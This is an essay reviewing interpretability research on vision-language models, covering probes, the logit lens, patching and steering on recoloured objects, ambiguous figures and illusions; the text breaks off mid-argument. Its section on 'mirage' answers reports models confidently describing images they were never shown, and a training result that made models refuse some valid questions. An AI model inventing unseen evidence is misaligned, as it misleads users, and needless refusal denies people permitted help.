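Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a banana recoloured blue, asks what colour the banana is, and gets the answer "yellow". The model may have lost the information about the blue colour during processing, or it may have kept that information and still answered from what it had learned about bananas. Illusions raise a similar question, but the banana case is simpler because only two answers compete, and researchers have studied pictures like this in much more detail.

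Most of this work examines hidden states, the vectors that each decoder layer computes for every token (an image vector or a word) in the sequence.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, much like the readouts that estimate a line's length or angle. To look for blue, they collect a hidden state **h** for each of many pictures and adjust the weights **w** and the constant *b* until

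*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

is close to 1 for blue objects and close to 0 for others. If the probe also works on new pictures, the hidden states contain the colour in an easily readable form. The model may still make no use of it. Probes can often find features that have no causal role in the model, as Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Line of Sight*.

The logit lens shows which word a hidden state favours. The decoder's last step converts the final hidden state into a score for every word, and the lens applies that step early, to the hidden state **h**ₗ of an intermediate layer:

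scores = *W* · LN(**h**ₗ).

LN is the model's final normalization, and *W* is the matrix that produces the scores. For the banana, one can check at each layer whether "blue" or "yellow" would score higher if the decoder stopped there. Intermediate layers don't have to produce words, though, so a low score for "blue" is weak evidence that the colour is missing.

Neither tool changes anything in the model, whereas activation patching does. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version with three runs. The clean run uses the normal picture. In the corrupted run, the researchers add enough noise to the image tokens to reduce the model to guessing. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one component to its clean value. If Δ is the score of the right word minus the score of the wrong one, the component's indirect effect is

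IE = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted).

If "blue" leads "yellow" by 3 in the clean run, trails by 1 in the corrupted run and leads by 2 in the patched run, the component's effect is 3 out of a possible 4. Instead of adding noise, researchers can copy hidden states from a run on another picture, such as one of an ordinary yellow banana.

Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs. The vector is usually the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of pictures. When Rajaram and colleagues steered the open model LLaVA-Next towards "pizza" while it processed a photograph of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting. A sparse autoencoder provides more specific vectors to add. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of these features correspond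 to recognizable concepts. Switching on a water feature at every image token made LLaVA-Next describe a moat beside a cannon that was on dry land in the image.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to reach its answer.

### Ten models and recoloured objects

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used all four tools in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They tested ten open VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters. Their pictures came from Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. Its makers chose objects with a typical colour, such as strawberries, and changed the hue but kept the texture and shading. For size, they reversed which of two objects is normally larger, for example by drawing a fly at 250 pixels next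 to a strawberry at 80. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 493 of the colour pictures and 727 of the size pictures.

The first analysis used the logit lens to find the layer at which the pictured colour stably overtook the usual colour. This crossover came 36% of the way through the decoder in DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through in Qwen2-VL. At the last layer, the pictured colour led for 58% of the pictures in InternVL2 and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision, with the other models in between. In all ten models, therefore, the usual colour, such as yellow for a blue banana, led less often than the pictured one. Larger versions of the two weakest models, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, did much better.

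The lens results also depended on scoring each colour word by the best of its six forms, including capitalized ones. In one model, BLIP-2, this moved the pictured colour from about 170th place to third among all the words the model could produce.

To test whether weak visual information caused the failures, they then measured the distance between the hidden states for the altered and normal pictures of each object. If the model had encoded the blue only weakly, the distance should have been smaller when it answered "yellow". In most models, the distance was about the same for successes and failures, with ratios of 0.81 to 1.20 between the two.

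Linear probes gave a similar result. A tenth of the way through the decoder, they detected the visual attribute with an AUC above 0.86 in every model tested, and by the middle layers the AUC was about 0.99. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the models' successes and failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour, and that the error arises in what they call arbitration, the choice between the image and learned knowledge.

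There is good evidence that the colour was available, but the comparison of successes with failures is weaker because the researchers seem to have used two different definitions of success. Judged by its last-layer scores, InternVL2 followed the picture in 281 of 493 cases (57%), but in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, its accuracy before any steering was 83.6%. For Qwen2-VL, the corresponding figures were 72% and 88.4%. Many of the "failures" may therefore be pictures whose colour the model would have named correctly, in which case we would expect them to resemble the successes.

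LLaVA-v1.5 has a smaller gap, and its distances were 20% larger in successes than in failures, a statistically significant difference. Weak visual information would produce this pattern, but the model had only 33 failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test, so their probes may partly have detected features that accompany the altered colour.

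The paper's main statistical argument is that a model's success rate correlates strongly with the gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer (0.847) and only weakly with the distance between hidden states (0.198). Both correlations use only seven models. The first is also nearly circular, because a success is by definition a case in which that gap favours the picture. The second compares distances that range from about 4 in one model to 179 in another, which may reflect only the scale of each model's vectors. A separate analysis of 3,451 individual cases is more persuasive. It found that the distance barely predicted success (AUC 0.528), but it sorted the cases in the same doubtful way.

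### What patching and steering changed

To test whether the hidden states affect the answers, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on 100 altered pictures each. At a layer near the crossover, they replaced the hidden states with those from the normal picture. When they replaced the states of all tokens, 60% to 84% of the answers switched from the pictured colour to the usual one. When they replaced only the last token's state, as is standard in work on text-only models, 0% to 1% switched.

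The higher figures can't show that the layers near the crossover are special, because the same result would occur at almost any layer. If every hidden state at a layer comes from the yellow banana, the later layers receive no other information, so they will produce the same first word as they would for the yellow banana. This also explains why no answer switched in the opposite direction, a result the researchers treat as further evidence about that layer.

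Replacing only the image tokens switched 51% to 84% of the answers, while replacing only the text tokens switched at most 2%, so at that depth the colour was still mainly in the image tokens. Replacing the hidden state of the last token made almost no difference, which casts doubt on the logit lens, because the lens had shown the two colours competing in that state. Later layers must have drawn the colour from the image tokens again, so a lead for "blue" at the crossover did not yet determine the answer.

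Every patch copied the model's internal states from a run on a normal picture into a run on an altered one. None of the patches corrected an actual error, though correcting one would be the natural way to find where a model that has encoded blue comes to answer "yellow".

Steering did repair some errors. The researchers added the average difference between altered and normal pictures to every token, or used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen 50 features associated with altered pictures and weaken 50 associated with normal ones. They tested three models on 293 pictures:

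| Model | Accuracy before steering | Gain from the average difference | Gain with the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 86.0% | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |

The largest gain from steering was 3.8 points, or 11 of the 293 pictures: steering corrected 14 of InternVL2's roughly 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones. These results are for the best of five layers, apparently chosen on the same pictures, so they probably overstate the benefit. Steering worked best in early layers and had almost no effect at InternVL2's crossover. The gains may be small because the altered objects had many different colours. Averaging over them would leave something closer to "this object has an unusual colour" than to "blue".

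The size results matter most for illusions but are the least reliable. When the researchers changed the question from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the results agreed in only 48% to 54% of cases, about what chance would give. They suspect that the models were responding to keywords instead of comparing the objects. Colour results were more consistent, with eight wordings of the question giving the same winner about 94% of the time in the three models they checked.

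### The picture in front of the model or objects in general

Golovanevsky and colleagues had found a different weakness using the same pictures. They asked three models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" With an altered picture, the models answered the first question correctly more than 80% of the time, but the second only 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when the picture was normal. Their usual error on the second question was to give the color shown in the picture.

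To make a steering vector, they subtracted the last token's hidden state under the "most" question from its hidden state under the "this" question for each altered picture, then averaged the differences. They tested the vector on cases where the model had answered wrongly. Adding it to the last token's hidden state over several layers moved 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual property to the pictured one. Steering in the opposite direction worked about half the time for colour and less often for size.

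This seems to contradict the finding by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues that steering the last token had no effect, but their vector came from a difference between pictures, while the earlier one came from a difference between questions. The results are consistent if the image tokens carry the colour and the last token carries information about which question to answer. The success rates aren't comparable, because Golovanevsky and colleagues counted only cases in which the model started with the wrong answer, whereas a model that is already right 84% of the time can gain at most 16 percentage points.

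For illusions, the paired questions would contrast "looks" with "is" instead of "this" with "most". A vector made from those two questions might well switch a model between reporting appearance and reporting physical fact. It would show where the model represents which kind of answer to give, but not whether the appearance report comes from a distorted representation of size or from a learned description.

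In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed more directly that visual information survives to the decoder's last layer. They used the altered animals from the counting test by Vo and colleagues, on which the three models they tested scored close to zero. They trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the image tokens at the last layer. When they gave it the tokens for an altered animal, the new picture had the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases. The generator had been trained only on ordinary photographs, with no such animals, so the extra leg must have come from the tokens, and the information must also have passed through the earlier layers.

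That is strong evidence that the models had the information and failed to use it, but it covers only coarse properties. The redrawn pictures lost fine texture, and a leg is a much larger feature than a 5% difference between two discs.

Li, Li and colleagues also looked for a single direction that controls whether the model follows the image. If **u** is a vector of length 1, they replace a hidden state **h** with

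**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + *c***u**.

This replaces the component of **h** along **u** with a fixed amount *c*, which has one value for following the image and another for following general knowledge. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for the researchers to find the direction in them, so the researchers found it in fine-tuned copies. They then used it to improve control in the original models, even without an instruction in the prompt.

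### Answers about pictures the model does not use

A model can also describe a picture it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

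The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without any images, it outscored both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark, and it gave plausible visual explanations. A detailed and correct description is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the picture. GPT-5 may be failing in a related way when it answers classic illusions from memory, since it also called lines equal when they were missing from the drawing.

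GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told there was no image and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues think the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present, but they didn't examine any model's internals, and they say the mechanism is still unknown.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) called a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the picture. In two open models, linear probes could partly distinguish these responses from others while the picture was present. On radiology questions, the probes were right 75% and 72% of the time in the two models, compared with 62% and 59% for a simple classifier given only the text.

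Probes on the *difference* between the hidden states with and without the picture reached 97% and 96% accuracy. But the label already depends on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses should come with similar hidden states, which means much of that accuracy follows from how the label is defined. The label is also flawed because a model may use the picture and still give the answer it would have given without it.

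Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds: the model either answers from the text alone or forms hidden states like those it would form if the missing picture were present. The researchers have not tested this hypothesis by intervention. If it is right, it complicates the search for illusions. A model that recognizes the Müller-Lyer figure might represent one line as longer in its decoder states because it has learned how the figure is described. The same distortion would be harder to explain this way in an encoder that has no access to the prompt.

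Two further results suggest that models often fail to use evidence available to them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that additional training lowered the rate of mirage answers to missing or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the models then also refused some valid questions. The training changed only the language model, so the visual input must already have contained most of the information needed to avoid mirage answers. The LessWrong post *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* reports that LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" when asked whether an object is in a picture, even if it is absent. Yet the model's hidden states seem to reflect the object's absence, and it does almost perfectly when it has to choose between two objects.

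### Why illusions are harder than bananas

When a model is asked the colour of a blue banana, the pixels support "blue" and prior knowledge supports "yellow", so the answer shows which source the model followed. An illusion involves three things that can differ: the measured property, how it looks to people, and the well-known description of the illusion. Textbook descriptions state both how the figure looks and how it really is.

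Take an Ebbinghaus figure with the small circles on the right, and then a version in which the left disc is 10% bigger:

| | Blue banana | Equal discs | Left disc 10% bigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured property | Blue | Same | Left |
| Appearance to people | Blue | Right | Right |
| Usual statement of fact | Yellow | Same | Same |
| Usual statement of appearance | None | Right | Right |

(In the display that Mazuz and colleagues used, a 10% difference would be far too small to cancel the illusion for an average person.)

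When the discs are equal, the model could answer "same" because it sees them accurately or because it learned the textbook answer, so tracing "same" and "right" through the layers would reveal little about the source of either. When the discs are unequal, these sources give different answers to a question about fact, and the logit lens could follow three distinct words. For the appearance question, however, both relevant rows of the table have "right", so the word alone can't distinguish distorted vision from a learned description. Distinguishing them requires knowing what size the model represents while it gives the report.

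The banana studies show that a VLM can hold accurate visual information and still give an answer that conflicts with it. This much carries over to illusions, so a VLM may report an illusion without having a distorted representation.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have decoded the length, size or brightness that a VLM represents while it reports how an image looks, and then altered that represented value to see whether the report changes. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study how models handle the duck-rabbit, but seeing that drawing as either animal is not a mistake about a measured property. Ranka and Chopra altered illusion-sensitive activations, but in image-generating networks that can't report in words.

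The closest attempt to trace this competition is by Watanabe and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on an image of a slanted line that points at the top dot in a column. Besides training probes on the encoder, they applied the logit lens to all 64 layers of the decoder. They supplied the start of an answer and read each layer's scores for the digits 1 to 9. After "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, became more likely in layers 35 to 45 and was briefly the most likely, with a probability of 40% to 50%. In later layers, the distribution centred on 5 instead. After "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most likely digit through the final layer, with a probability of 94%.

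The researchers conclude that the model forms the right answer and that late layers overwrite it when the task is a visual judgement. This is possible, but they used only one picture, and its right answer was 1. The digit 1 may lead in the middle layers because it is a common number or because the answer options start with it. The final 5 could be a guess at the middle of the column. A column in which the line hits the seventh dot would test both possibilities. If 7 rose in the middle layers and a lower dot then replaced it, the case for an overwritten answer would be much stronger. The researchers also didn't change any hidden states, so they can't show that the early 1 influences the answer.

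A full experiment could use the Ebbinghaus figure and an open model whose answer about which disc looks larger switches when the surrounding rings swap sides. The experimenter could choose the model using Watanabe's normal, reversed and control drawings. They would then train readouts of disc size as in MindSet: Vision, but on several decoder layers as well as the encoder, because a distortion might appear only after the model has recognized the figure.

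The next step is to ask which disc looks bigger and read both sizes from the same run. Suppose each disc is 100 pixels wide, and the readout gives 104 for the disc among small circles and 97 for the other. If the readout is linear with weights **w**, one can change its estimate by exactly *δ* pixels by adding a multiple of **w** to the hidden state:

**h**′ = **h** + (*δ* / |**w**|²) **w**.

The estimate rises by *δ* because **w** · **w** = |**w**|². The experimenter would lower the estimate for one disc by 4 and raise the other by 3, so that both equal 100. If the model then answered "same", its report would depend on the represented sizes. If it still chose the disc surrounded by small circles, a learned rule would be the more likely explanation.

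In a second test, the experimenter could swap the represented sizes of the surrounding circles and leave the discs alone. A model that applies a rule about small circles should then switch its answer to the other disc, while one that reports distorted disc sizes should keep its answer if the swap comes after the layers where those circles affect the represented disc sizes.

If the answer didn't change, the reason could be that the model never uses the direction **w**. Researchers should therefore first try the same change on two bare, equal discs. If increasing one disc's encoded size by 10 pixels makes the model call it bigger, as a real 10-pixel difference does, the model uses the direction. Random vectors of the same length should have no such effect. Later layers may still undo a change. In one of the networks that Ranka and Chopra tested, the injected activations caused a massive disturbance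 in the next block, which then absorbed it.

A newer kind of lens might help find where to intervene. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) measure how small changes in an intermediate state affect the decoder's final state, average these effects over many examples, and use the averages to translate the intermediate state into words. Their lens also works on the vision encoder, and editing the concepts it finds can change a model's answers. But it detects concepts such as "bicycle", and a high score for "bigger" would not show how much bigger, or whether the word comes from measuring the image or recalling the textbook answer.

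Qwen2.5-VL-72B would be a good model to start with, because its weights are public and Chen has measured its large Müller-Lyer error, which apparently comes from including part of the outward fins in the line's length. If a readout from the encoder includes that extra length, and correcting the length there removes the error, the encoder is the source. If the encoder's estimate is accurate, the model must add the extra length later.

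## Ambiguous figures that can be seen in two ways

A bistable figure can be seen in two ways. The long shapes on the duck-rabbit's head can be a beak or a pair of ears. People can see the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing, from above or from below. In the drawing of a young and an old woman, the young woman's jaw is also the old woman's nose. Unlike in illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, where equal lines look unequal, no measurement can show that either reading is wrong, so a tester has to look at how often a model reports each one and what makes its answer change.

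### How people see bistable figures

People who keep looking at a bistable figure usually switch between its readings. In *Divergent mechanisms of perceptual reversals in spinning and wobbling structure-from-motion stimuli*, 45 people watched a static Necker figure and reported an average of 7.7 reversals a minute. People can influence these reversals to some degree but can't stop them, according to *What happens in the brain of meditators when perception changes*. A consistent human observer therefore alternates between the same two readings.

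Whether observers see both readings of a figure depends on what they know. *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures* (Rafetseder, Schuster and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier experiments in which adults hardly ever reversed a figure unless someone had told them it was ambiguous. Once they knew, about half found the second reading.

People tend to see the same reading of an ambiguous figure first. Wiseman and Watt (2025), in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, asked 300 people what they had seen first. For the duck-rabbit, 213 said the duck and 85 the rabbit. For the drawing that can be seen as a younger or an older woman, 226 said the younger and 69 the older. For Rubin's vase, whose outline also forms two facing profiles, 180 said the vase and 103 the faces. Context also affects which reading people see. Wiseman and Watt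 describe a Swiss study in which people tended to see the duck-rabbit as a rabbit around Easter and as a duck in October.

In an online survey described in *Seeing Double* (Filevich, Becker and colleagues, 2017), a large proportion of the 282 respondents reported seeing both readings of an ambiguous figure at once, although psychologists generally assume that people see only one at a time. Seventeen of the respondents then lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures that could be seen as a face or a landscape. The periods in which they reported seeing both were about as stable as those in which they reported seeing only one.

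A VLM usually encodes a picture once and then answers. Forty answers from forty new conversations are therefore more like the first impressions of forty people than like one person's reports over several minutes. If 28 of the answers were "duck" and 12 were "rabbit", the split would closely match the one Wiseman and Watt found, but the model would not have switched between the two views as a person does while looking at the figure.

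### The first large test

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) tested twelve models that are now old. They collected 29 bistable images, made 116 versions of each by changing the brightness and tint, and also rotated the images in steps of 10 degrees. For each picture, they measured the probability each model assigned to each of two labels, such as a duck and a rabbit.

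Most models were clearly biased towards one reading. On average, the bias was towards the duck, the cube seen from above and, most strongly, the two faces in Rubin's vase. Only the two Idefics models and LLaVA-1.5-13B were more balanced. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on most models, while rotating the image had more.

The researchers conclude that wording influenced the models more than changes to the image did, but their detailed results are less clear. Replacing a label with a synonym usually had a mild effect, and switching between the seven prompts made little difference on average, though it changed some models' preferences a lot. The BLIP-2 models provide better evidence that language influences preferences. They had learned from the same images and captions but used different language models, and on some figures their preferences were almost opposite.

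The comparison with people was limited. Three students reported what they saw first in most of the images, and their answers had little in common with the models'. For Rubin's vase, the researchers used a 2012 study in which 70 people judged eight versions of the figure. People favoured the faces in some versions and the vase in others, but the models never favoured the vase.

### Moving a model from duck to rabbit

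In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) asked which changes to the picture or the question make a model switch readings, and whether it names only one reading at a time. They studied five open models from the LLaVA family, which all use the same type of CLIP vision encoder, and ran some of the tests on four other small open models.

Models may recall a famous drawing instead of interpreting the picture in front of them. The leading models in Ullman's test, for example, mistook an ordinary duck for the duck-rabbit. For this reason, Takatsuki and colleagues also generated 50 new pictures that each look like a duck's head and, after a quarter turn, like a rabbit's. They made 100 candidates and kept those that another AI model identified correctly at both angles in at least four of five attempts. For comparison, they made pictures with a duck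 and a rabbit side by side, and others with only one of the animals.

The prompt told the model to list every animal in the image. The researchers began the answer with "I see a" and read the probabilities of the possible next words, which gives more information than a single sampled answer.

All five LLaVA models favoured the duck when the duck-rabbit was upright, but favoured the rabbit when it was rotated slightly. The nine models also switched from one animal to the other at a definite angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures. People show a similar reversal when a figure rotates. Rotation did not cause this switch in the models when the picture contained two separate animals.

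The researchers then moved a small red circle across the duck-rabbit. A circle near the rabbit's mouth made the LLaVA models more likely to answer "rabbit", and one near the beak made them more likely to answer "duck". The pattern resembled a map of where people look when they see each animal. The match was less clear in two of the four other models, so it may depend partly on the encoder that the LLaVA models share.

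Hints in the question also changed the answer. "It's Easter" made rabbit words more likely, as in the Swiss study, and "It starts with 'r'" had a stronger effect. But hints had little effect when the picture didn't support the suggested answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 when the picture showed just the other animal.

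A letter hint may affect the choice of word more than the reading of the picture. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown a plain rabbit and the hint called for a word starting with "d", it assigned most of the probability to other animals, such as deer, dog and donkey. In people, too, an answer can change while the reading stays the same. Brouwer, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Age biases the judgment rather than the perception of an ambiguous figure*, found that older people gave higher estimates of the age of the woman in the young-and-old drawing but were no more likely to see the old woman.

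### Why the models name only one animal

To find out whether the models would report both readings, the researchers took the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and calculated what share of their total probability went to continuations naming more than one animal. They also asked the models how many objects were in the image.

| Picture (five LLaVA models) | Probability of answering "1" object | Share naming more than one animal |
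|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| New ambiguous pictures, at the angle where the model switches | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 0.00–0.03 | 98–100% |
| Raven-bear, three models | 0.18–0.60 | 43–51% |
| Raven-bear, the other two models | 0.84 and 0.94 | 0% |

The raven-bear picture shows one animal or the other depending on which part the viewer takes as background. Three models often counted two objects in it, and the same three often named both animals. This suggests that models may name only one animal in the duck-rabbit because that drawing contains one head. When a model is asked to list the animals, one name is then a reasonable answer, whether or not the model has detected both possibilities.

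Takatsuki and colleagues tested this explanation by copying the vector for one image patch at a time from a picture with two separate animals into the model's processing of an ambiguous picture. A few patches made the model more likely both to answer "2" and to continue with "and" after naming an animal, so the two responses share some causes. In one of the five models, however, some patches affected the likelihood of "and" but hardly changed the count, so counting can't be the whole explanation.

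Some models can also name more than one animal when the prompt suggests it. When the prompt said "There are two animals", the share of answers naming several animals rose to between 37% and 56% in two LLaVA models, but it hardly changed in three of the non-LLaVA models.

### Evidence for both animals inside the model

The internal analysis focused on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers divided the final scores for "bird" and "rabbit" into contributions from each part of the language decoder. Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20, and both animals remained candidates up to the output. Much of the increase between layers 20 and 26 came from attention to the image patches.

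Applying the logit lens to the patch vectors produced "bird" for some parts of the head and "rabbit" for others. When Takatsuki and colleagues set the vectors for one animal's patches to zero, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to zero, so the answer depended on those vectors.

Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches, and the model's answer roughly followed that balance. The letter hints worked differently, with information about the letter reaching the last word of the prompt mainly in layers 15 to 20. Only about 3% of the hints' effect came from a change in which parts of the image the model drew on, though the researchers had expected such a change.

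In this model, the picture therefore supplies evidence for both animals, and a hint mostly affects the answer without changing that evidence. The researchers draw no conclusions about experience. They did not study reversals over time, and they note that a different answer after "look again" could come from random sampling or from reasoning again about the same encoded picture.

One suggested test is to show a model a series of gradually rotated pictures in both directions, to see whether an earlier reading influences the next one. Rafetseder and colleagues ran a related test on people, using drawings of one animal that changed into another over 15 steps. Adults switched to the new animal at about the eighth picture on average, while children aged three to five switched at about the twelfth. If a model also kept its first reading for longer when the series ran in order, its readings would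 depend partly on what came before. However, if its earlier answers were still in the conversation, it might just be repeating them.

### Captions and encoder features for the same images

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B's captions for bistable images with its vision encoder's representations of them. The 83 images included all 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues and 53 from AmbiBench, a newer collection of ambiguous images. Agate generated 40 captions per image with neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?" and used another language model to classify them.

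For 38 images, one reading clearly dominated the captions. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither reading. For example, all 40 captions for a Necker cube described it only as "a wireframe drawing of a cube."

Agate then asked about those ten images while offering the two readings as options, such as whether the cube was viewed from above or below. The model now chose a reading for all ten, favouring one by at least 70 to 30 for seven images and splitting about evenly for the three Necker cubes. Agate takes this to mean that the model had information about the readings that it hadn't mentioned. That is plausible for the seven images where it clearly favoured one reading, but guessing would also produce an even split.

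To examine the encoder, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP layer that supplies LLaVA's image vectors. For each type of figure, Agate used plain pictures of each reading, such as ordinary ducks and rabbits, to find 15 features that responded to one reading and 15 to the other. These features separated the plain pictures almost perfectly.

Agate counted a reading as active if its features responded more strongly to the ambiguous image than they typically did to plain pictures of the *other* reading. By this standard, both readings were active in 50 of 69 images:

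| Figure | Both readings active |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young and old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Rubin's vase | 7 of 16 |
| Schroeder stairs (which people can see from above or below) | 1 of 4 |

The standard for counting an image as supporting both readings is too easy to meet. The threshold for the rabbit features is their median response to plain ducks, so about half of the plain ducks would exceed it, and nearly all of those would activate the duck features too. Roughly half of a set of unambiguous ducks could therefore count as supporting both readings, and that is the baseline for judging the 72% for bistable images.

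The results for the duck-rabbit and the Necker cube are well above half, but the images of each figure are versions of one drawing, so they aren't independent cases. Many of the plain pictures were generated scenes of ducks and rabbits in ponds and fields. If most of the ducks were on water and most of the rabbits on grass, some "duck" features might respond to water. The drawings may also activate features differently from the scenes simply because they are drawings. A fairer test would apply the same classification to new, unambiguous drawings in the same style.

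### Steering the captions

Agate next tried to change the captions by adding the features for one reading to the encoder's vectors. It did this only for images in which both readings had counted as active, and collected one caption per image at each of six strengths.

| Figure | Captions without steering | Steered towards | Weakest steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit (12 images) | 92% duck | Rabbit | 17% | 33% |
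| Hidden face (10) | 30% face, 50% background | Face | 40% | 60% |
| Hidden face (10) | 30% face, 50% background | Background | 40% | 50% |
| Young and old woman (7) | 100% neither | Young woman | 0% | 0% |
| Young and old woman (7) | 100% neither | Old woman | 0% | 0% |

The 33% for the duck-rabbit is four captions out of twelve, compared with two at the weakest setting. With only one caption per image, a difference of two could easily be chance. Steering the hidden-face pictures towards the background produced no more background captions than not steering them. The change towards the face is larger, but is only three extra captions. Agate did not compare these results with the effect of adding random features, so we can't tell how much of any change is specific to the chosen reading.

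Agate reports that steering had some success with the duck-rabbit but never produced either reading of the young and old woman. It concludes from this difference that the model settles on a reading after the vision encoder.

A failure to change the caption is weak evidence for this, because the unsteered captions for these drawings never described the woman as young or old. Steering may have made the encoded woman younger while the model kept describing her hair and hat. At the strongest setting, the captions did include an exaggerated eyelash and a large hair accessory, so the added features were reaching the language decoder. A better test would be to steer the encoder and then ask the model directly whether the woman is young or old.

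The failure could have other causes. The 15 features might separate plain pictures of young and old women without being the features the language decoder uses to judge age. Agate also cites research suggesting that only about 10% to 15% of the features in a CLIP encoder can be steered reliably.

The abstract also describes the young-and-old figures as balanced, meaning that the model chooses each reading about half the time when it has to pick one. But according to Agate's detailed results, only the Necker cubes were balanced, and the model favoured one reading of the young-and-old figures in the forced-choice test. Since Agate never steered the Necker cubes, the experiment can't show how steering affects the model's reading of balanced figures.

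### Where the choice happens

Part of Agate's conclusion follows from LLaVA's design. The question never reaches the vision encoder, so it can change the reading only after the encoder has processed the image. The encoder may still influence which reading the model reports, and if adding rabbit features really did produce more rabbit captions, that would suggest it does.

The experiments by Takatsuki and colleagues are more convincing because they removed evidence that the model was using. They suggest that the encoder passes on evidence for both animals and that the language decoder turns the stronger evidence into a word. A small rotation can change the model's answer because it changes the relative strength of the evidence for each animal. This claim is narrower than saying that the decoder makes the choice on its own, and the internal evidence for it comes from small LLaVA models with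 the same type of encoder.

A vision network can also favour one reading without any language. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures along a scale from duck to rabbit and compared people with eight image classifiers. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier on the scale than people did, and more sharply. A VLM's preference could likewise begin in its encoder, and the reading of some pictures may be largely settled before the language decoder receives them. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that overconfident image vectors make VLMs give less varied answers about ambiguous pictures, although they weren't studying bistable figures.

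A model can give the same answer almost every time even when it retains evidence for both readings. Suppose it gives "duck" a score of 4 and "rabbit" a score of 1, and every other word is very unlikely. At temperature 1, it would answer "duck" about 95% of the time, or in about 38 of 40 captions. At a temperature near zero, it would answer "duck" in all 40. The evidence for "rabbit" would still be present in every run. If rotating the image slightly changed the scores to 2 for "duck" and 3 for "rabbit", the model would answer "rabbit" about 73% of the time at temperature 1.

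A person who reports only a duck may be in a similar state. *Non‐stimulated regions in early visual cortex* describes a theory that the brain continues to register evidence for the reading the person isn't seeing. That evidence gradually destabilizes the current reading until the other one takes over. A VLM that encodes a still picture once has no similar process acting on the encoded picture, so it can keep giving the same answer indefinitely.

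## Whether an appearance report describes anything inside the model

If a VLM consistently reports that the top Müller-Lyer line looks longer, one could draw three conclusions. The weakest is that the model represents the line as longer than it is. A stronger one is that this representation causes the report, so the model is describing how it represents the figure. The strongest is that the model has an experience, meaning there is something it is like for the model to see the lines.

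Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. A network can contain a distortion that has no effect on its output. When Ranka and Chopra copied illusion-sensitive activations into a denoising model, the pixels did not measurably change. A VLM could likewise encode the top line as longer but take its answer from a textbook description. Even if the distortion did cause the answer, that would not show whether the model experiences the illusion, just as a worn spring that changes a bathroom scale's reading does not show that the scale feels anything.

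A report may also be accurate when it describes no illusion. In Chen's tests, the inducers had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5.5's judgements of size. If Opus represents the sizes accurately, two equal lines look equal to it in the only sense the evidence supports, even though it can predict that people will see them as unequal.

### Yampolskiy's test for experience

One proposal goes directly from illusions to experience. Yampolskiy (2017), in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, offers a test for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what red looks like. The argument has five steps:

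1. An illusion is a discrepancy between a stimulus and an agent's awareness of it.
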